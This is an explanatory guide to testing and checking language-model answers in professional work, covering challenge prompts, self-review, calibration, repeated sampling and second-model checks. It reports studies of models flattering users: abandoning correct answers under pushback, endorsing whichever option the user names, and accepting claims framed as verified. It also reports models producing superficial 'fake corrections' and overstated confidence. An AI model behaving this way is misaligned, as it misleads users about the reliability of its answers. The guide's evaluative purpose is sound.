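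(1 − a) × c − a × k

The first term is the gain from corrected errors and the second is the loss from abandoned right answers. The gain is larger when

a < c / (c + k)

For GPT-5.2 and "Are you sure?", *c* was 6/67, or 9%, and *k* was 72/133, or 54%. Challenging it would have helped only if its accuracy had been below about 14%, but its accuracy was 66.5%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the break-even point was about 95%, above its accuracy of 84.5%, so the challenge helped. Under this rule, routine challenges become riskier as a model gets better at a task, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

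Lee's own experiments tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions, challenging their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results depended heavily on how long the reply could be. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (words or parts of words), it corrected 12% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which may have been chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. It may therefore be better to ask a model to work through the problem again than to demand a quick yes or no, though larger models may behave differently.

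In Lee's tests, as with GPT-4's apologies to the consultants, the opening words of a reply were a poor guide to whether the model had changed its conclusion. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet it gave up only 20% of its right answers on the same questions. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect, although Lee tested this only with short replies.

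### Questions that carry more information

Asking "Are you sure?" gives a model no new information about the subject, only a sign that the user has doubts, and the model may respond to those doubts. Adversarial questioning, which probes an answer with objections, opposite framings or altered facts, works better when it produces something the user can check or compare. Five forms are useful in professional work.

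**Ask for the strongest contrary case before revealing a view.** Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a tenant has validly ended a lease:

> A tenant gave notice by email to end the attached lease. Set out the strongest argument that the notice was invalid, and quote the clauses it relies on.

The prompt does not reveal which side the lawyer is on, so it avoids the bias towards a user's stated view that was measured in the question-framing experiment. It may also lead the model to mention a clause that the original answer omitted.

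The danger is that models can argue well for wrong answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told seven models to write short arguments for wrong options on an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. In a fresh conversation, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option, without naming the source, and asked again.

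GPT-5.1 gave up its right answer in 23% of these trials. Rates for the other models ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt also attributed the argument to the model's own earlier output, GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30%. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning, which may have made the models easier to mislead.

The model can therefore produce a good contrary argument even when its original answer is right, so getting one is not evidence of an error. The argument is useful for the specific claims it makes, which can be checked. If it quotes a clause requiring notice by post, the lawyer can read that clause. Pasting the argument back into the chat and asking the model which side is right would repeat the experiment in which GPT-5.1 dropped almost a quarter of its right answers.

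**Ask opposite versions in separate conversations.** The lawyer could put one of these questions in each of two new conversations, with the same lease attached:

> Was the tenant's notice to end this lease valid?

> Was the tenant's notice to end this lease invalid?

If the model answers "yes" to two opposite questions, at least one answer must be wrong. The questions need separate conversations because a model that can see its first answer can make the second one match.

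In Parikh's study of everyday decisions, models asked "Should I go with Willow?" or the same question about the other option endorsed the named option 71% of the time on average. They must therefore have endorsed both options in at least 42% of cases. Someone who asked about only one option would not have noticed.

Matching answers are less informative. They show that the wording did not change the answer, but a model can give the same wrong answer to both versions, so the test misses errors that don't depend on framing.

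**Change a decisive fact.** If the conclusion really depends on a fact, changing that fact should change the conclusion. Take the newspaper seller who pays €2 a copy, charges €10 and should order 80 copies. Someone who wants to know whether a model's order depends on the costs in the right way could start a new conversation and ask:

> A newspaper costs the seller €8, sells for €10 and is worthless the next day. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. How many copies should the seller order?

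Each missed sale now loses €2 and each unsold copy costs €8, so the same rule as before gives 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%, or 20 copies. If the model recommends 50 in both cases, it is not using the costs properly. Restating the whole problem is better than asking "Would your answer change if a copy cost €8?", because that question is a hint that the answer should change.

The same test works in reverse, by changing facts that should not matter and checking that the answer stays the same. For example, Romasanta and colleagues reversed the order of two options when they tested ChatGPT's strategic advice. If a recommendation changes with the order of the options, a manager has good reason to distrust it. The test requires the user to know which facts should matter, and a model can pass it while consistently applying a wrong rule.

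**Ask what evidence would overturn the answer.** This question turns a disagreement into a list of things to look up:

> You concluded that the tenant's notice was valid. Which facts or documents would reverse that conclusion if they existed? Where could I look for each one?

Asking the model what facts would change its answer doesn't require it to retract or defend anything, so the result depends less on how readily it gives way. The question also establishes in advance what would count against the answer. If the model says that a clause requiring notice by post would be decisive, and the lawyer finds such a clause, any supporting analysis the model produces later shouldn't count for much. The argument for this prompt is practical, and it depends on somebody checking for the facts the model lists. The list may also omit the most important fact, since the model can overlook the same thing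 in its list as in its original answer.

**Ask for a specific, checkable flaw.** A request to "criticise this memo" tends to invite general remarks about more context or further analysis, which would fit almost any memo. A narrower request is easier to act on:

> Find the step in this memo that is most likely to be wrong. Quote the sentence, explain the error, and name the clause or source that would confirm it. If you find no error, say so.

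The last sentence matters because a model told to find faults will produce some whether or not they exist. The request assumes there are faults, and models often accept what a request assumes. The arguments Nikeghbal and colleagues collected show how easily a model can argue against a correct answer. On 89% of the questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly and then also argued for at least one wrong option.

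If a model reports a serious fault in every memo it reads, sound or flawed, the lawyer can't use that report to tell whether a particular memo is sound. The same is true if the lawyer asks for three faults and gets three. The lawyer can gauge the problem by running the prompt on a few memos already known to be sound and counting the faults the model reports. If an objection is specific, the lawyer can at least check it quickly. For example, if the model objects that clause 14 of the lease requires notice by post, the lawyer can read that clause.

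## Can a model find the errors in its own work?

A user can ask the model to review an answer instead of challenging it. A useful review involves noticing that something is wrong, finding the mistake and fixing it. Models can be good at one of these and poor at another. A professional who will make the corrections needs the model's help only with the first two.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and correction separately, using school-level maths problems and three older models. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions (82%), but corrected only 45 (27%) when told to verify its work and correct any errors. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of 148 (10%) yet corrected 43 (29%), presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even when the model hasn't found the mistake. The study tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's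 82% may partly reflect a tendency to flag any solution, right or wrong.

Models can locate their mistakes more easily when their work has clear steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models solve problems in separate steps, each containing one observation, calculation or deduction. The models then named the first faulty step in their wrong solutions, and a program restarted each solution from just before that step. Three stronger models judged that 36% to 90% of the restart points, depending on the model tested, came before the first real mistake, compared with 17% to 67% when the solutions were written as continuous text. Restarts from before the first mistake were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer.

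Those figures cover only solutions that the researchers had already marked as wrong. When the models judged the solutions themselves, they flagged about 76% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. If 20 of every 100 solutions were wrong, only about 43% of the flagged ones would be wrong. The full procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong solutions and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. By the break-even rule for challenging a model, a procedure with these rates would improve the accuracy of a model whose first answers are right less than about 73% of the time, and reduce that of a more accurate one.

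### An early negative result and newer evidence

In 2023 the evidence on self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 76% to 38% after one round.

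Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the models could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy rise under that rule, but someone who doesn't already have the answer can't apply it. In another earlier experiment, the review prompt contained instructions that the original request lacked. Putting them in the original request gave a score of 82%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75%. This is a good reason to state all requirements in the original request.

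Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must set each of many variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, a kind of problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Reviewing their own answers raised accuracy from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, and no model replaced a right answer with a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 9.3%, so its accuracy hardly changed.

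Professional work includes both kinds of task. Checking that a contract uses its defined terms consistently, or that a column of figures adds up, resembles the puzzles. Judging whether an indemnity clause is reasonable is closer to the exam questions, because the model has no list of conditions to check its answer against.

Routine revision can still do harm. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 open models on yes-or-no reading questions and for 10 of 28 on school maths. These counts are a rough guide because the models did not all follow the same procedure. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17% to 43% on the maths problems but changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Zhang also compared five ways of asking for a revision, on reading questions only. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least,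 and forceful instructions to switch answers mostly added new errors. In medicine, *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) found that reflection sometimes fixed an error but could also preserve faulty reasoning or introduce a new mistake.

### What reasoning models have changed

Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. This working often includes phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check that", and some of it corrects mistakes. Much self-correction happens before the user sees an answer, which may be why Stav and colleagues found that a separate review helped their strongest models less.

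Checking seems much less useful after the model has reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and found that once a model had proposed an answer, the rest of its working mostly repeated or justified it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers when it checked its work after answering, all by changing their format. Another model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

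*FoE* (2026) tested this more directly by inserting prompts that signalled an error into the models' working. While a model was still on its first solution, 67% of its responses were genuine corrections. In the alternative solutions that followed, only about 5% were, and most of the rest were "fake corrections". These experiments may have used models weaker than current ones, but they show why the appearance of checking is poor evidence of real checking. Reading a model's visible reasoning can reveal a mistake or an unsupported assumption that you can check, but it cannot prove that the model carried out a check it mentions or that the written steps produced the answer.

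### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one case, the question was "What is 1 + 1?" and the error was "The answer is 3." A model that corrects this error in the user's message but not in its own reply has the knowledge it needs.

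Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply / success rate with the same error in the user's message)

where success means reaching the right final answer despite the error. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of those in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. The figure is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that models miss 64.5% of their own errors.

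The likely cause is training. Most of the ordinary training examples that Tsui examined contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while typical examples written by reasoning models contained dozens. Consistent with this, reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% in the other models, but this requires writing into the model's reply, which most commercial models don't allow.

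The blind spot was measured with inserted errors, and its size depends on that. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case attributing the errors to a user would not have helped.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a model is more likely to correct a wrong claim when it seems to come from outside the model's own reasoning. They inserted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In other runs, they gave the same instruction but also supplied an identical copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory entry. They counted a correction only when the model named the wrong claim and rejected it.

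In 10 of the experiment's 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the outside labels produced a statistically significant rise in explicit corrections, of 23 to 93 percentage points. For one model, a second copy of the claim inside its own reasoning raised the correction rate by 7 points, while a copy labelled as memory raised it by 53, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect.

Chen and colleagues checked final answers for two models and found no significant improvement. Without any relabelling, Qwen2.5-72B named the wrong claim in only 17% of trials but reached the right final answer in 77%. Llama 3.3 70B never named it but still reached the right answer in 70%. Both models had often worked around the error without mentioning it. That is harmless if the user needs only the final number, but a colleague who reuses an intermediate figure would repeat the mistake.

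Each combination used no more than 30 tasks. The researchers had selected tasks on which the model failed to correct the claim unprompted, so the rises would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time, whatever its label, so changing the label could not improve its results. Models rarely adopted a wrong claim from an outside source, but when the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the stored memory as true and not verify it, its adoption rate rose from 3% to 70%. Someone who wants a document reviewed should therefore not introduce it as already verified.

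### Reviewing in a fresh session

In fresh-session review, a user pastes a model's work into a new conversation and has a model review it there. This makes the work look like outside text. The new conversation contains nothing from the exchange that produced the work, including the earlier reasoning and any opinions the user expressed.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five errors planted to measure how well a reviewer finds them, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

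Song scored the reviews with F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with precision, here the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A reviewer that catches every error but is right in only 10% of its findings has an F1 of 18%. The table shows averages over the individual pieces.

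| Type of review | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Separate session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was significantly better than a second review in the same session, so a new conversation seems to be the better place for a second look. However, its lead over a single same-session review was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

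An earlier version of the paper claimed that it did. While re-examining the records, Song found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output, so he excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead over a single review statistically significant. The other runs also lack the raw output needed to verify them. The fresh session's F1 ranged from 37% in the first run to 24% in the third.

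Language also complicates the comparison, because the model reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh one. Using English could have helped the fresh reviews, if the model reasons better in English, or hurt them, because the scoring program compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors. The precision figures may also be too low, since a finding that matched no planted error could have identified a real mistake that Claude had made.

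The differences between kinds of error are larger than those between the two leading methods:

| Planted error | Fresh session | Same session, one review | Same session, second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact or number | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 35% | 31% |
| Unsuitable for its intended setting | 13% | 18% | 16% |
| Likely to mislead the reader | 19% | 18% | 12% |
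| Important omission | 19% | 20% | 14% |

Each cell shows the share of planted errors that the reviews found. Even the best method missed about half of the factual errors and four-fifths of the omissions.

### Chain-of-verification

A general request for a review leaves the model to decide what to check. Chain-of-verification, a method introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), makes the model turn its draft into specific questions. Suppose a memo says that clause 9 of a lease lets the tenant leave on 30 days' notice. The steps are:

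1. Draft. The model answers the original request and produces the memo.
2. Write check questions. The model lists questions that could expose mistakes in the draft, such as "What notice period does clause 9 require?"
3. Answer them separately. The model answers each question, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't contain the draft.
4. Revise. The model compares these answers with the draft and corrects any discrepancies.

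The separation in step 3 matters because a model that can see the memo may repeat it. The wording of the questions matters for the same reason, since asking "Does clause 9 require 30 days' notice?" would put the draft's claim back into the check.

Samanta and colleagues adapted the method to judge whether solutions were right, and it modestly raised the detection rate, from 55% to 59%, with no change in the false alarm rate. The method's main weakness is that the same model answers the check questions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model relying on its own knowledge may confirm a wrong answer, especially in specialised fields where details change. For example, a model that gets a tax threshold wrong in the draft can repeat the error in the check.

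Supplying the lease or the current tax table reduces this problem, because the model can answer from the document. Tools can also help, provided the model acts on their results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models checked whether the web links in their answers worked and replaced those that didn't. GPT-5.1 finished with 0.6% dead links, compared with 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, which ran the same checks but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

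### A procedure for self-review

No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem described above.

1. Save the draft, open a new conversation and paste in the finished work, along with any documents it must agree with. Leave out the drafting conversation, and don't say that anyone has already checked the work. Song's reviewers saw no source documents, but a reviewer without the lease has little chance of noticing that a summary omits one of its clauses.

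2. Ask for a list of problems without a rewrite. For a memo about a lease, the request could be:

> Review the attached memo against the attached lease. Divide its reasoning into numbered steps and identify the first step that does not follow from the lease or from earlier steps. Then list any factual errors, any contradictions, and any relevant clauses the memo leaves out. For each problem, quote the passage and the clause that shows it. If you find no problems, say so.

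3. Pick out the facts on which the conclusion depends and turn each into an open question. Put these questions to the model in another new conversation, with the source documents but without the memo, and compare the answers with the memo yourself.

4. Check each reported problem against the source before changing anything. A model told to revise may replace good work. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its original clue in about 99% of turns when told to reconsider, and its average score fell.

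5. If the work needs another review, give that review a narrower task, such as checking only the dates or looking only for missing clauses. Repeating the general request may mostly add false alarms. As Samanta and colleagues' models went through more rounds of correction, they became much worse at recognising the right solutions that remained.

This procedure works best for finding contradictions, arithmetic slips and statements that conflict with a document in the conversation. It is likely to miss omissions that no supplied document reveals, advice that doesn't suit the client's circumstances, and false claims that the model makes in every conversation. It is also poor at catching invented sources, because a fabricated reference can be consistent with the rest of the text.

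In Song's own paper, for example, a fresh-session review of the draft found 15 errors, including two serious mismatches between the abstract and the tables, but none in the references. A later session focused on the references found false or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references. The first published version still attributed figures to Tsui that, according to Song, do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song removed them after checking every citation against its source.

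## What do stated confidence and repeated answers show?

A model can repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work, so knowing which answers are unreliable helps a user decide what to look up. Two methods need no outside source: asking the model how confident it is, and asking the same question several times to see whether the answer changes.

### Stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

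| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

This model is overconfident at both levels. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points

By this measure, recent models do fairly well on medical exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The average error was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and 13 points for GPT-4o. It also varied by specialty, from 4 points in dermatology to 14 in social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

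A model's stated confidence can have a small calibration error and still not help a reader decide which answers to check. A model that is right 91% of the time and always states 97% confidence has an error of only 6 points, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly as uniform on a Chinese nursing exam, according to *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*. It gave high confidence to 232 of its 237 answers, including 67 of the 71 wrong ones. Its high-confidence answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for all its answers.

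The Brier score penalises this kind of uniform confidence more effectively. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 four-option questions, some deliberately unanswerable. Someone who guessed every time and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, but five models scored worse than the guesser would.

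Harder tasks can produce much larger gaps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. The model that made each repair then reviewed it and estimated the chance that it worked. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked models to match three short exam answers to their writers' ages and genders.

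| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Software repair | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Software repair | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Matching writers | Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Matching writers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% |
| Matching writers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Matching writers | Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
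| Matching writers | DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |

Across the wider experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, although it looks almost perfectly calibrated here. Gemini and Grok tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. The matching task used only three texts, and the 17-year-old's was unusually formal, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary work.

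The software repairs are closer to professional work, and the estimates there barely helped to tell good repairs from bad. Given one successful and one failed repair, GPT-5.2 Codex rated the successful one higher 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 55% and Gemini 3 Pro 51%. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure (called the AUROC).

Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence. Across the three models, the share of failed repairs given at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%. However, GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates about as much for good repairs as for bad ones, so it didn't get better at spotting failures.

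Stated confidence can be more useful when the prompt asks for it on each item and specifies what to base it on. In *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models answered mortgage underwriters' questions about bank statements, such as which deposits count as large, and tended to list too many transactions. The researchers asked the models to score each transaction from 1 to 5, based on how many assumptions were needed to include it, and dropped everything below 5. This improved overall results for six of seven models, although GPT-5.5's gain could be due to chance and DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of list questions with a wrongly included transaction fell from 37% to 29%, while the share with a missing one rose from zero to 3%.

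A model's internal signals may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to stated confidence. Users of commercial products can't read such signals, but they can observe how much a model's answers vary.

### Asking the same question again

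Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model has little basis for a date or a figure, it may give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

1. Ask the identical question several times, each time in a new conversation.
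2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups.

The measure of spread is semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose someone asks ten times how many days' notice a statute requires. Seven answers say 30 days, two say 60 and one says 90. With natural logarithms,

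H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten answers with the same meaning give H = 0, and ten with different meanings give about 2.30. A simpler measure, often called self-consistency, is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 70% in this example. With only a few answers, a user can just look at how they split.

Asking a question only a few times can miss the variation in a model's answers. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time, a second 20% and a third 10%, three answers will all match about 35% of the time, five about 17% and ten about 3%. Someone who sees two different answers can stop repeating the question and look the fact up.

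Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple maths, using ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for a version that treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning. The models they used are now old. Grouping answers by meaning also takes judgement. For example, the automatic method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

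Later work mostly supports the link between consistency and accuracy. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) found the link in eight datasets covering question answering, summarising and writing database queries. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared consistency with stated confidence. Four models diagnosed 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times each. The table shows the AUROC for three signals. The third is an answer's frequency multiplied by its average stated confidence.

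| Model | First stated confidence | Agreement among 20 answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 76% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 58% | 63% |

Agreement between repeated answers was far better than stated confidence for Gemini and about as good for the other models. The researchers devised the combined score on these same cases, so it may work less well on others. About ten repetitions were enough, but ten runs of GPT-5 took an average of 16 minutes per case.

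### Checking a long document

Two memos on the same subject will differ in wording, order and emphasis even if the model gives the same facts each time, so they have to be compared claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how much the answers varied.

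A cheaper method is to generate the whole document several times and check whether the other versions support each claim in the original. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares several methods and recommends this one when both cost and performance matter.

For example, a memo says that a supplier was founded in 1998, employs 4,000 people and lost its largest customer last year. An analyst generates five more versions. All five give 1998, three give other staff numbers, and only one mentions the lost customer. The staff number needs checking. The lost customer is harder to judge, because the other versions may simply have left it out. The analyst can start several new conversations and ask an open question about it in each, such as "Which large customers has this supplier gained or lost recently?"

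A doubtful claim also makes any claim in the memo that depends on it doubtful. If the staff number is unreliable, so is a later figure for revenue per employee. *IUQ* (2026), a method that questions a model about each claim in a long answer, carries some of the uncertainty about one claim over to the claims that follow.

Variation is harder to interpret when a task has several reasonable answers. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), models sorted customer feedback into themes. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable of the unassisted models that qualified for the comparison. Even so, by the study's measure, more than half of its themes changed between two runs on the same 100 comments, and nearly three-quarters changed when there were 5,000 comments. Some of the lists of themes may have been equally good, but a manager who ran the analysis only once could easily mistake one possible list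 for the customers' main concerns.

### The same wrong answer every time

If all ten of a model's answers give the notice period as 30 days but the statute sets it at 60, the semantic entropy H is still zero. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, repetition exposes guesswork but not a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as a common misconception it learned in training.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well repeated answers reveal errors in open models. It classed an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on errors that varied. On self-consistent errors it scored 36% to 54%, roughly the level of chance. That is almost inevitable, since the researchers had selected those errors for their lack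 of variation. More worryingly, larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that holds for current models, repetition will catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

Contract review gives some of the best evidence on how common these errors are in professional work. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. For each of 93 contracts, they asked about one statement 12 times, using four request formats. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts, with a few unusable responses treated as wrong.

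| Model | Contracts with 12 identical answers | Right when all 12 agreed | Right when answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 92% | 51% |

Variation between repeated answers was therefore a good reason to recheck them. Flagging answers that varied would have caught 39% of Gemini's errors and about 58% of the other two models' errors, but would also have flagged 11% to 14% of correct answers. For the remaining 42% to 61% of errors, the model gave the same wrong answer all 12 times. Taking a majority vote among three answers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

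Agreement can be a much weaker sign of correctness on difficult questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed graduate-level science questions that students had put to GPT-4.1, repeating each question 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than the 52% for all questions. In a smaller test of newer models, the error rate at that level of agreement was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the official answers may be wrong, which would make these rates too high.

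Other studies define consistent errors differently, so their figures can't be averaged:

- Llama 3 8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading dataset, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026).
- In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models traced paths in images and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.
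- In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong. But in 78% of the cases where a model was consistently wrong, it gave the same wrong answer to all three variants of the question.
- Three models selecting genes from experimental data were almost perfectly stable between runs, yet some of their selections had nothing in common with those of standard statistical software, as *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports.

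Toles and colleagues argue that most errors in their mortgage test came from settled false beliefs. Each question came with different sets of documents, and when Gemini got a question wrong with one set, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong with another. For the other models the ratio was between 3 and 6.8. Guessing can produce the same pattern, which weakens this evidence. A model that always got half the questions right and guessed on the rest, with a 50% chance of success, would have a ratio of 3. The individual mistakes are more persuasive. For instance, Gemini treated all wire transfers as international, and a model that applies such a rule will probably apply it every time.

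Changing irrelevant details between repetitions may expose some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 one question about each of 30 contracts, repeating the identical prompt so that each question was asked 12 times. All 12 answers agreed on 29 contracts, but they were wrong on five of those. When the researchers varied the format, for instance by asking the question alone or among 16 others, the answers agreed on only 23 contracts and were wrong on one of those. The results for the other two models changed much less. The order of multiple-choice options is also worth varying. When Ding shuffled it, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of 48 questions.

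## Is a second model an independent check?

A model that reviews its own work can repeat the mistake it made while writing, and it can give the same wrong answer each time it is asked. Using a different model to check the work helps to the extent that the second model is an independent check, meaning that its mistakes don't have the same causes as the first model's.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions without seeing each other's answers. Each gets 100 wrong. When both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The user trusts an answer if the models agree and looks it up if they don't.

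If the errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 10% of the questions the first gets wrong, the same rate as on all the others. But the errors may be correlated, meaning they tend to fall on the same questions. The last column of the table assumes that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
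| Both wrong, with the same answer | 6 | 30 |
| Different answers | 184 | 120 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.7% | 3.4% |

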